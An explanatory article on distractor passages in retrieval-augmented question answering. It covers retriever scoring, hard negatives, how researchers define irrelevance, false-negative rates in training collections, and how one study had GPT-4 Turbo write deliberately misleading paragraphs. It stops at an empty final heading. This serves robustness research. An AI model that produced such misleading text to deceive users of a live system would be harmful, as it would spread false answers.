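# Distractor passages that retrievers rank highly: how they are made and how they differ from random noise

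## How a retriever scores passages

A distractor passage is text that does not answer a question but may lead a language model towards a wrong answer. Distractors appear in systems that search a collection of documents before answering, because the search can return text that is on topic but lacks the answer. Researchers who test these systems select or write distractors on purpose, and a fair test needs distractors that a real search program would have returned.

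A retriever is a program that scores every passage in a collection against a question and returns the highest-scoring ones. Each passage gets a single number, which does not directly record whether the passage contains the answer. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example "In what city was Julius Erving born?", about the American basketball player. A retriever may rank a passage about a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore next to one that gives his birthplace, New York City, although any reader can tell that the Baltimore passage does not answer the question.

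### Retrieval before generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using retrieved passages placed in its prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes RAG as a combination of two memories. Parametric memory is what the language model can answer from training alone. Non-parametric memory is a searchable index of text, which engineers can replace when facts change, without retraining the model. The paper's index was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

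The retriever returns the k passages that score highest for the question, the "top k". The system joins these to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the joined text. k is tiny compared with the number of passages in the collection. Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten passages per question, while Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, supplied only the highest-scoring paragraph.

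In one of the two designs that Lewis and colleagues propose, the model works out the probability of an answer once for each passage and then adds up the results, weighted by retrieval probability:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the question, z a passage and y an answer. The retriever's score determines both which passages are used and how much weight each one gets. A simpler design puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt and uses the score only to select them. Both designs select passages by rank, so a retriever that must return ten passages will return ten for every question, including one that nothing in the collection answers.

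### Matching words

The older family of retrievers compares words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, write as follows for a question q and a passage d:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

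The sum runs over the words t of the question. For each word, f is the number of times it occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b were set to 1.5 and 0.75 in their experiments, and k₁ is unrelated to the k in "top k". With those settings and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence of a word, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs. For the same count, the fraction is smaller in a longer passage.

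IDF, the inverse document frequency, weights each word by its rarity:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{M-m_t+0.5}{m_t+0.5}$$

M is the number of passages in the collection, and m is the number that contain the word. If "Erving" occurred in 200 of 21 million passages and "born" in 2 million (invented counts), their weights would be about 11.6 and 2.3, so the name would count about five times as much as the verb. The question contains "city" but not "New York", so only the common word "city" in the answer, "New York City", adds to a passage's score.

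Word matching fails when a question and the passage that answers it use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron", but BM25 does not match "bad guy" with "villain".

### Comparing embeddings

Dense retrieval is meant to close that gap. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that a program can compare texts by arithmetic. The Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) of Karpukhin and colleagues uses 768 numbers per text and has separate encoders for questions and passages.

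The similarity score of a question and a passage is usually the dot product of their embedding vectors, calculated by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the results. Some systems instead use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only their directions matter. The two measures are equal when both vectors have length one.

The score needs only the embedding from each passage, so the system can encode the whole collection in advance (21,015,324 passages for DPR). When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and uses a fast search library to find the nearest passages.

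An invented example with three axes instead of 768 shows how a retriever scores a distractor. Knowledge bases write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City). The three axes represent how strongly a text concerns the subject Erving, the relation of being born somewhere, and the answer. The question has the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), with a little weight on the answer axis because it asks for a city, even though it does not contain the answer. A gold passage contains the correct answer, and the random passage is text chosen without regard to the question.

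| Passage | Embedding | From subject | From relation | From answer | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Distractor | (0.9, 0.4, 0) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Random passage | (0.05, 0.1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |

The distractor has a value of zero on the answer axis, but its score is still within 0.04 of the gold passage's because it contains more about Erving. If its subject value rose from 0.9 to 0.96, it would score 0.97 and outrank the gold passage. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, and containing the answer is only one of the things that raise it.

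Unlike the toy example, real embeddings have no axis labeled "answer", and any trace the answer leaves is spread over hundreds of numbers. The table also leaves out the axes that would show the random passage's own subject. Without them, its vector is very short, and dividing by that length would give it a cosine of about 0.81 with the question. If its full length were one, like the others, the cosine would be about 0.09.

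### Rerankers

The encoder computes a passage's embedding before any question arrives, so it can't tailor the summary to the fact being asked about. A reranker, a slower model that reorders the retriever's top results, avoids this by processing the question and passage together. It is usually a cross-encoder, a network that takes both texts as one input and can therefore relate individual words of the question to individual words of the passage.

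Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* that a cross-encoder is too slow to search a large collection, because it must process every passage again for each new question. They apply theirs only to passages that a faster retriever has selected. A reranker can move a distractor down that list, but it cannot add a gold passage that the retriever missed.

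Benescu and de Jong try a large language model in the same role, asking it to rate each passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They argue that similarity to the question is a good rule of thumb for relevance but not the same thing, since a passage can answer a question without resembling it. They put the price of GPT-5.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, having the model read 21 million 100-word passages for a single question would cost more than $2,600. Embedding the same collection with Google's Gemini model, at $0.15 per million tokens, would cost a few hundred dollars, and the embeddings could be reused for every later question.

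### Training by contrast

An encoder does not place "villain" near "bad guy" until training has moved them together. Dense retrievers learn this by contrast. Each training example holds a question, one passage that belongs with it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). Training adjusts the encoder so that the positive's score goes up relative to the negatives' scores. The quantity to minimise is

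$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}}$$

where s⁺ is the positive's similarity score, each s⁻ is a negative's score, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to small differences. Karpukhin and colleagues use the formula without a temperature, which amounts to τ = 1. Izacard and colleagues use 0.05.

The choice of negatives strongly affects how much the encoder can learn, as the toy scores show. With τ = 0.05, training on the gold passage against the random passage alone gives a loss of about 0.00000003. The encoder already separates the two, so it learns almost nothing from the pair. Replacing the random passage with the distractor raises the loss to 0.37, which gives the encoder more to learn. A passage that a retriever scores highly but that doesn't answer the question is called a hard negative when it is used as a negative in training.

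Karpukhin and colleagues compare three sources of negatives: random passages, passages that BM25 ranks highly although they lack the answer, and gold passages from other questions. Their best model combines the last two. It trains on batches of 128 questions and uses the other 127 gold passages as negatives for each question, which adds almost no computation because the system has already encoded them. Each question also gets one BM25 passage as a hard negative.

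### The two versions of Contriever

Wu and colleagues measure similarity with Contriever, a dense retriever by Izacard and colleagues. Contriever has two versions with the same architecture but different training data.

The original version learned from unlabelled text, without questions or marked answers. Izacard and colleagues took stretches of 256 tokens from Wikipedia and a large web crawl, cut two random spans out of each stretch and deleted about a tenth of the tokens. The two spans formed the positive pair. Spans from other documents were the negatives, and the training run behind the later, tuned version kept 131,072 of them available at a time. The loss falls when the encoder gives similar embeddings to two spans from the same document, which mostly requires recognising a shared subject.

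The tuned version starts from that network and is trained further on MS MARCO, a collection built from real Bing queries. Sentence Transformers' *MSMARCO Models* lists over 500,000 training examples and 8.8 million passages. Each query comes with a gold passage, so here the encoder does learn from questions and the texts that answer them. Izacard and colleagues trained one model with random negatives for 20,000 steps, used it to find hard negatives, and then trained a second model that was given a hard negative for a query 10% of the time.

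*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) treats "Contriever" and "Contriever MSMARCO" as separate models. This is safer because a weakness of plain Contriever may not carry over to the version tuned on MS MARCO. Other papers use the name more loosely. Mallen and colleagues say that their Contriever was further trained on MS MARCO. Wu and colleagues took some of their retrieval results from Mallen and colleagues' published files, which suggests that the tuned version retrieved those passages. However, they say only that they used "the Contriever model" to compute their own similarity scores.

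### The question sets

Most experiments on distractors use a few public question sets. PopQA, from Mallen and colleagues, has about 14,000 questions, including the Erving question, made by fitting triples from the knowledge base Wikidata into templates for 16 relations. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, which does the same for 24 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each and questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, with answers that human annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.

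## What makes a passage irrelevant

Each of these question sets comes with an answer key, but researchers still disagree about what a passage must contain to count as relevant. As a result, one group would use some texts as distractors that another would leave out of the test.

### Two working definitions

Wu and colleagues call a passage relevant if it leads to or entails an exact answer, even a wrong one. (A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence.) In one of their examples, a language model wrote a passage about Julius Erving from memory and put his birth in East Meadow, a suburb on Long Island, while the answer key has New York City. They class such passages as relevant, alongside gold passages. An irrelevant passage cannot support any possible answer but contains names or places that may distract a model.

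*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) instead defines relevance by the correct answer. A passage is relevant if it contains that answer word for word or entails the sentence "the answer to {question} is {answer}". Any other passage is irrelevant and can serve as a distractor. The East Meadow passage is irrelevant because it never mentions New York City.

The difference affects what a test measures. Amiraz and colleagues show a language model a question and one irrelevant passage. They tell it to answer only from the passage, and to output NO-RESPONSE if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

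$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A model that reads the East Meadow passage and answers "East Meadow" has followed its instructions exactly, yet it gets the worst possible score. This cannot happen under Wu and colleagues' definition, which doesn't count the passage as irrelevant. Their definition also doesn't depend on the answer key being right. Its drawback is that someone has to establish that a passage suggests no answer at all, whereas a program can compare a passage with a known answer. There is also a fair argument for counting cases like East Meadow somewhere, because a false answer misinforms the user even if the model reasoned faultlessly from a false text.

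### Hard cases

The table applies both definitions to six kinds of passage. Most of the classifications are inferred from the wording of the definitions, since neither group states them explicitly.

| Passage | Wu and colleagues | Amiraz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a false answer as fact | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Gives the birth date of Lincoln's son, for a question about Lincoln | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
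| Calls a wrong answer "a common misconception" | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, unless the denial gives away the right answer |
| Offers a wrong answer with "may have" | Probably relevant | Irrelevant |
| Contains the answer string by accident | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Gives a right answer that the key lacks | Relevant | Irrelevant |

The clearest example of an irrelevant passage comes from Amiraz and colleagues, who pair the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with a sentence saying that his eldest son, Robert, was born in 1843. A careless reader could mistake this for the father's birth date, but the sentence doesn't support that reading.

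Passages that deny a claim are harder to classify. Another of their examples is "It is a common misconception that students do not pay tax on earnings". This correctly answers the question of whether students pay tax, because denying one of two options leaves the other. But ruling out one city as a person's birthplace leaves thousands of possibilities. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem. When they ask GPT-4 Turbo for text that connects Erving with Baltimore, they forbid it to claim or hint that he was, or was not, born there.

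A passage meant to deny wrong answers can also assert one by mistake. Amiraz and colleagues asked a language model for a passage that would mention wrong answers only to reject them. The question was who started "roses are red", and the answer key gives Edmund Spenser. The passage rejects Shakespeare, Byron and Chaucer, but it also traces such verses to the French poet Pierre de Ronsard, with no disclaimer. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard, although the gold passage was in the same prompt. Here the model repeated a false statement, which is a different failure from misreading a denial.

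One genuine misreading involves the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). The distractor mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but describes its connection to the song as a popular misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, again with the gold passage in the prompt, which is a mistake under either definition of irrelevance.

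It is not obvious how doubtful a hedged statement must be before it stops counting as an answer, and neither Amiraz and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues set a threshold. Amiraz and colleagues give the example of a sentence suggesting that the Pyramids "may have been built" with an encircling embankment. The sentence lends some support to a possible answer, so it is not irrelevant by Wu and colleagues' wording.

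A passage can contain the correct answer by accident and still be irrelevant. If the question is where Erving was born, a passage about an exhibition game he played in New York City contains the correct string but no information about his birth. Amiraz and colleagues describe a relevant passage as one that also gives useful context for answering, but their automatic check looks only at whether a passage contains or entails the answer, so it would discard this one as a possible distractor. That is a sensible precaution, because a model could get the right answer by copying the city's name without any evidence that Erving was born there, and this would be undetectable from the score.

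Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of mislabelled training data, gives the example of the MS MARCO query "meds that can cause irregular heartbeat". The gold passage lists several drugs. Another passage, which the collection treats as a non-answer, warns that lithium may cause an irregular heartbeat. Lithium is a correct answer, but a check against an answer key made from the gold passage would accept the lithium passage as a distractor.

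An accurate passage can still be hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. One question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer key gives April 2005. Amiraz and colleagues' retriever found a passage about a later English dub, which began on the channel on September 29, 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven language models they tested. A reader who knows about the 2005 run would see that the passage is about a different broadcast, but one who doesn't would reasonably take 2007 as the answer. Whether a passage "leads to" an answer can therefore depend on what the reader already knows, which a definition based only on the text cannot account for.

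### Random noise, negatives and counterfactual documents

The same experiments also include other kinds of text that don't answer the question. Random noise resembles the question only by chance. Hard negatives are much closer to distractors, but Amiraz and colleagues point out that people define hard negatives by their effect on the ranking system, and distractors by their effect on the model that writes the answer. One passage can be both, and researchers often take both from the top of a retriever's list. A false negative is a passage that answers the question but is mistakenly labelled irrelevant.

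A counterfactual document supports a false answer as if it were true. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, generate such documents while building a benchmark of how uncertain RAG systems are. They convert open questions into multiple-choice ones, which requires believable wrong options. For each question they have Gemini write a wrong answer together with a realistic document that backs it up and contradicts the original source. The document is there to make the wrong option plausible. (They use the word "distractor" for the option itself, not for a passage.)

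A counterfactual document, which gives a false answer to the question, would count as a distractor under Amiraz and colleagues' definition but not under Wu and colleagues'. The argument for keeping it separate is that a careful reader can reject a distractor from the text alone, by noticing that it never answers the question, but needs outside knowledge or a second source to reject a well-made counterfactual document. A test that includes both therefore doesn't measure reading skill separately from trust. Text that someone plants to deceive the users of a live system belongs in a third category, because its purpose is to cause harm rather than to measure performance.

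*URAG* also shows how making wrong options harder to reject can push them towards being correct. Nguyen and colleagues count a question as challenging if the correct answer entails at least one of the wrong options, according to an entailment model. On CRAG, a general question set, the share of challenging questions rose from 31% with a simple prompt to 96% after three rounds of rewriting. But if the correct answer really does entail an option, that option is also true, so human annotators need to check the finished questions, as they do for *URAG*.

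Nguyen and colleagues also tested random noise in the same benchmark by adding ten randomly picked documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. The accuracy of a plain RAG system fell from 0.72 to 0.47 on checking claims in dialogues and from 0.76 to 0.22 on describing code changes, while its accuracy on a set of simple coding tasks barely changed (0.86 to 0.85). But they drew the extra documents from each task's own database, and the one for code changes comes from a single large software repository, so many of those documents probably shared a subject with the question and were not pure noise.

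### Checks that keep a distractor honest

The simplest way to check that a passage is irrelevant is to search it for the answer in the key and discard it if the answer appears. This check wrongly discards passages that contain the answer only by accident, as with the exhibition game, and misses passages that paraphrase it. For example, Amiraz and colleagues include a question about when the first airbag was put in a car, with the key "during the 1970s". A passage that dated the event to 1973 would answer the question but still be kept as irrelevant.

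An entailment test is meant to detect paraphrases. A model trained for this task receives the passage as a premise and "the answer to {question} is {answer}" as a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Amiraz and colleagues combine this test with the string match and discard a passage if either test finds the answer in it. Both tests check only for the answer in the key, so neither would detect the lithium passage.

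The remedy is to remove questions with many possible answers, as Wu and colleagues did before building their passages. This reduced their EntityQuestions sample from 25,500 questions to 24,031 but removed none of PopQA's 14,267 questions. That is a little surprising, since PopQA's templates include "What is [subj]'s occupation?" and many people have had more than one occupation.

A general-purpose language model can also do the screening by judging whether each passage answers the question. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, measured how well this works on 4,222 passages that human judges had graded from 0 to 3. Grade 1 means that a passage seems related to the query but does not answer it, which is close to the definition of a distractor. About 32% of the passages had that grade, though all had come from the top ten results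 of some search system.

Across the five strongest models and three prompts, a "not relevant" label was right 82% to 98% of the time, but a "relevant" label was right only 39% to 69% of the time. Passages that a model wrongly labeled relevant tended to repeat the query's words. For GPT-4o, these passages contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for the passages it correctly rejected. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better.

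The model's "not relevant" labels are more reliable than its "relevant" ones, which helps test builders because they keep the passages labeled "not relevant". But the screen also discards many true distractors, especially those that repeat the question's wording, which a retriever that matches words will rank highly. Screening with such a model therefore leaves fewer relevant passages among the distractors, but it probably also makes the test easier.

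Instructions to the writer, such as Wu and colleagues' ban on claims about Baltimore, prevent some errors. But a language model may not follow them, as the Ronsard passage shows, so written distractors need checking as much as retrieved ones.

### How often "negatives" hold the answer

The best evidence on false negatives comes from work on training data for retrievers. Most large collections mark one or two passages per question as relevant. For MS MARCO, human assessors looked at a few passages from a basic search system and picked the relevant ones. Every other passage became a negative by default, including those nobody had read.

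Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed those defaults in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, using a method for relabelling hard negatives that they call RLHN. GPT-4o-mini compared each question's hard negatives with its gold passages and flagged any that seemed relevant. The stronger and more expensive GPT-4o then rechecked the flagged cases. The table gives the share of questions with at least one suspected false negative after each step, calculated from their counts.

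| Collection | Questions | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |

Thakur and colleagues write that 56% of MS MARCO questions have at least one confirmed false negative, but their own counts, 326,301 out of 485,823, give 67%. Each MS MARCO question has about 25 hard negatives. Of all the questions with a confirmed false negative, 58% had just one and 19% had two. If MS MARCO follows that distribution, roughly one in twenty of its hard negatives would be a false negative.

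Choi and colleagues reached a higher rate on the same group of collections. In their method, ARHN, an open-weight model extracts from each passage the snippet that answers the question, or marks the passage as having none. It then ranks the snippets by how well they answer. The method relabels a negative as a positive if it ranks above the gold passage, and removes it from the training data if it has a snippet but ranks lower. With up to ten hard negatives per question, Qwen3-32B relabeled 1.6 on average as positives and removed another 2.2, which left about six in ten as safe non-answers. Not all the removed passages are false negatives, because the prompt accepts partial answers and supporting evidence as snippets.

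The smaller Qwen3-8B promoted 3.1 and removed 3.9. The extra cases look like the smaller model's errors rather than false negatives that the larger one missed. Choi and colleagues trained a retriever on each version of the data and scored it with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant results near the top of the list. Training on the 32B model's version raised the score from 0.508 with the original data to 0.521, while training on the 8B model's version lowered it to 0.501.

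Even the better models agree only moderately with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.39 between GPT-4o and human assessors on 670 question-passage pairs, and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B on 500. Both samples came from questions where a model had already found a false negative, so these were difficult cases.

Some of the mistakes are obvious. One HotpotQA question asks which is a food magazine, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. In another case, the gold label was wrong. The question asks when the premier professional ice hockey league was established. A passage labelled negative gives the right year, 1917, while one of the gold passages gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded.

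The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but it is clear enough that passages treated as "negative" in these collections have often just not been labeled, and that this problem is much worse for broad web queries than for narrowly worded questions.

### What an unnoticed answer does to a test

The relabelling studies measured harm to retriever training, and nobody should carry their rates over to tests that check for answers. The effect on a test is easy to work out, however. Suppose that a share c of the supposed distractors hold the answer. Let d be a model's true distracting effect, averaged over real distractors, and let a be the probability that it answers when the answer is present. The measured value is then

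$$m=(1-c)\,d+c\,a$$

Take c = 0.16, the share of negatives that Qwen3-32B promoted, and a = 0.95 (an invented figure). An easily distracted model with d = 0.60 would score 0.66, close to its true value. A rarely distracted model with d = 0.02 would score 0.17, more than eight times its true value, because the test penalises it for answering questions correctly. Even with c = 0.02, its score would be nearly double the true value. Faulty test items therefore account for a larger share of the measured distraction in better models.

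Selecting the hardest distractors makes it more likely that a passage containing the answer will be mistaken for a distractor. Such a passage gets a distracting effect close to 1, so it tends to be chosen as the most distracting. Amiraz and colleagues compare eight ways of obtaining a distractor and, in one analysis, keep the highest-scoring passage for each question. If each candidate independently had a 2% chance of containing the answer despite the checks, about 15% of questions would have at least one such passage among the eight. This is why they remove relevant passages before computing any scores.

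Other measures can understate or overstate a model's robustness. Wu and colleagues offer the model three options: its own earlier answer, the answer that the irrelevant passage suggests, and "I'm not sure". Their misrepresentation ratio counts how often the model switches to the suggested answer. If the question has several correct answers and the suggested answer is one of them, the ratio counts a reasonable switch as a failure. If the passage supports the model's earlier answer, the model has no reason to switch and appears more robust than it is.

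## Three grades of irrelevant text: unrelated, partially related and related

An irrelevant passage may be about the person in the question or about someone else, and a test that combines the two can't show which kind misleads a model. Wu and colleagues therefore construct irrelevant text in three grades of closeness to the question, which they call unrelated, partially related and related information. Earlier experiments mostly used random passages, low-ranked passages, or top-ranked passages that lacked the answer. They think a good search system may filter out such passages before the language model sees them, so a model could do well on the test and still fail in use. This concern applies less to top-ranked passages, which have already passed at least the first stage of a search.

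### Ten passages per question

Wu and colleagues started with questions that come with triples. They took 14,267 from PopQA and 25,500 from EntityQuestions, sampling 1,500 for each of the 17 EntityQuestions relations that PopQA does not cover.

For each question, Contriever fetches ten passages from the Wikipedia collection that DPR searches. Wu and colleagues reused the published results for PopQA and ran the retrieval for EntityQuestions themselves.

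The ten passages supply real text about the question's subject. Wu and colleagues also pool them with the passages for every other question on the same relation and take wrong answers from this pool. An average PopQA relation has about 890 questions, so its pool holds up to 8,900 passages. An average EntityQuestions pool holds up to 15,000.

### Unrelated information

To make unrelated information for the Erving question, Wu and colleagues search the birthplace pool for passages that contain another subject and that subject's own object, and take the one with the highest similarity score. It is about the American politician Charles Joseph Bonaparte, whose triple is (C. J. Bonaparte, place of birth, Baltimore).

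The printed excerpt begins in the middle of a speech to young women about their degrees. It then describes Bonaparte's townhouse in north Baltimore and his country estate outside the city, but never mentions his birth. The rule requires only that both names appear, so an unrelated passage can contain a wrong city without connecting it to the relation in the question.

Even an "unrelated" passage, the lowest of the three grades, is far from random noise. This one has nothing to do with Erving, but it was selected twice for its high retriever scores. Contriever first ranked it in the top ten for a birthplace question, and it then scored highest for Erving's question among thousands of such passages. If the scores in a pool of several thousand followed a bell curve, the highest would be roughly three and a half standard deviations above the average. An arbitrary passage from the full 21 million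 has been through neither selection.

A search for Erving's birthplace would not necessarily return the Bonaparte passage. That passage was already in the collection when Contriever searched for Erving, so either it made the top ten or at least ten other passages outscored it. This assumes that the same version of Contriever did the searching and the scoring, which is uncertain. Erving is a famous basketball player, so passages about him can easily fill the list. A passage about somebody else's birthplace is much more likely to make the top ten when the subject is obscure and has only one or two passages. The unrelated grade is therefore realistic for some questions and too easy for others, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often the chosen passage appeared in the question's own top ten.

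### Partially related information

Partially related information consists of two joined paragraphs. One is a passage from the question's top ten that contains the subject but not the object. For Erving, this passage mentions his nine children and his birth date and describes the style of play he helped popularise, but doesn't mention New York City. Wu and colleagues don't say which passage they take when several of the ten qualify.

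The other paragraph introduces the wrong object. To choose that object, they again score every passage in the relation's pool against the question, then take the answer from the highest-scoring passage that contains one. Here the answer is Baltimore, so they fetch the opening of its encyclopedia article, which describes the most populous city in Maryland and doesn't mention Erving.

The Baltimore paragraph quotes the 2020 census, but the collection that Contriever searched dates from December 2018, so the paragraph must have come from a later edition of Wikipedia. Both halves of the joined text are genuine encyclopedia text, but no retriever could have returned them as a single passage. The closest real equivalent is a prompt that contains two separately retrieved passages, one on Erving and one on Baltimore.

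Matching on names can also select a passage about the wrong thing. For the question "Who founded Åkerö Castle?", about a Swedish manor, the passage meant to cover the subject is mostly about an old apple variety also called Åkerö. It mentions the manor only because the apple was probably named after it. Wu and colleagues join this passage to an introduction to the field marshal Carl Gustaf Wrangel, the wrong answer. The result counts as partially related, but it is clearly further from the question than the Erving example, so this grade covers a wide range of closeness.

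### Related information

For the top grade, GPT-4 Turbo writes the text. Its prompt contains the question, the right subject, the wrong subject and the wrong object, and asks for three paragraphs that subtly mislead a reader while connecting Erving strongly with Baltimore. Each paragraph makes the connection differently:

- **Misleading linkage** ties Erving to Baltimore directly. GPT-4 Turbo writes that he played a memorable game there and that local fans still remember it.
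- **Common characteristics** compares Erving with Bonaparte and must mention that Bonaparte was born in Baltimore. The paragraph praises the dedication of both men in their different fields.
- **Fictional anecdote** invents a scene involving both men, again with Bonaparte's birthplace. At a charity event in Baltimore, Erving receives a historical object connected with Bonaparte.

GPT-4 Turbo must also avoid any claim or hint about Erving's birthplace, and it may return "null" if a paragraph is too hard to write.

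The variants can lead to two different mistakes. To be misled by the linkage paragraph, a reader has to infer that a man was born in a city because he played there. The other two variants already contain the words "born in Baltimore", so the reader only has to apply them to the wrong man. A single result for "related information" combines both kinds of mistake.

This table shows what each text contains in the Erving example.

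| Text | Erving | Bonaparte | Baltimore | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | Yes | Yes | One Wikipedia passage |
| Partially related | Yes | No | Yes | A Wikipedia passage joined to an article's introduction |
| Misleading linkage | Yes | No | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Common characteristics | Yes | Yes | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Fictional anecdote | Yes | Yes | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |

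Baltimore appears in every row, so the wrong option in the multiple-choice test can stay "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" while only the supporting text changes.

The wrong object sometimes varies, though. Another of their examples asks where the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner was born. The three written paragraphs link him to the botanist Dawson Turner and to Great Yarmouth, while what appears to be the unrelated passage is about the naturalist Edward Drinker Cope. If the test offered Great Yarmouth as the wrong option, a passage about Cope would give a model little reason to choose it, and the unrelated grade would seem less harmful than it is.

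### How far the prompt's rules hold

Wu and colleagues added the ban on birthplace claims to prevent false context. The ban covers only the relation in the question, so GPT-4 Turbo can make up everything else. The anecdotes are fictional by design, and the memorable game in Baltimore may never have taken place.

The Åkerö example shows both kinds of slippage. One paragraph dates the castle's architecture to the seventeenth century, but the gold passage dates the present building to 1752–1757. Another says that Wrangel helped develop many castles across Sweden and compares his influence to what can be seen in the "construction and design" of Åkerö. It doesn't name him as the founder, but the comparison reads as a clear hint, which the prompt forbids.

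The generated paragraph could also contain the correct answer. The prompt never mentions New York City, so GPT-4 Turbo isn't told to leave it out, and a paragraph on Erving's career could easily mention it, since he played for the New York Nets. Amiraz and colleagues' string match would remove such a paragraph. Wu and colleagues describe checks on the answers that models gave from memory, including an entailment test, but no equivalent check on the paragraphs from GPT-4 Turbo.

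*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) objects more broadly that the synthetic contexts in such tests differ from what a system really retrieves, which usually comes from credible sources such as Wikipedia and established news outlets. This objection barely applies to the unrelated text, which is an unaltered Wikipedia passage. It applies somewhat to the partially related text, which artificially joins real sentences, and fully to the related text. A vague story about a charity event might influence a model that has learned to rely on encyclopedic prose less, or more, than a passage in that style would, and the three grades alone cannot show which.

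Writing such text is still useful because Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a passage that links an arbitrary person to an arbitrary wrong city, so a test that relied on existing passages would have very few questions. It also lets the test builder choose the wrong answer in advance. The drawback is that related text then differs from partially related text in two ways at once, since it is closer to the question and is written by a machine rather than a person.

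### Questions lost along the way

The recipe fails for many questions. Wu and colleagues give the number left after each step.

| Step | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 14,267 | 25,500 |
| After removing questions with many possible answers | 14,267 | 24,031 |
| After constructing the irrelevant text | 11,234 | 13,380 |
| Usable for GPT-4 Turbo | 8,457 | 9,953 |
| Usable for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6,487 | 9,346 |
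| Usable for Gemini Pro | 4,687 | 5,549 |
| Usable for Llama2-7B | 6,246 | 10,760 |

The construction step removed 21% of the PopQA questions and 44% of the EntityQuestions questions that reached it. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a lack of suitable Wikipedia passages for the partially related grade. They also mention "null" replies from GPT-4 Turbo but do not say how many questions each cause removed.

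A question can fail at the partially related step because Contriever finds no passage that names the subject, or because every passage that names the subject also contains the answer. The second is likely when a question asks where a minor musician was born and the musician has only one short article, which opens with the birthplace. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes EntityQuestions as mostly about less popular subjects, which would explain why it lost twice as large a share of its questions.

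The surviving questions therefore probably lean towards subjects that Wikipedia covers at some length. This limits how widely any result applies, because retrieval helps most with obscure subjects, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* also found, and the construction tends to drop questions about them.

The last four rows have a different cause. The test measures whether a model abandons its earlier answer, so it needs questions on which the model's answer is stable. Wu and colleagues asked each model every question without any passages, then removed cases where the answer was inconsistent or did not follow from the background text the model wrote to support it. This left 42% of the constructed PopQA questions for Gemini Pro and 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. Within one model, the three grades can use the same questions, so they are safe to compare. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because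 one model's set may contain more questions with well-learned answers that the model is unlikely to change.

### Scores by grade

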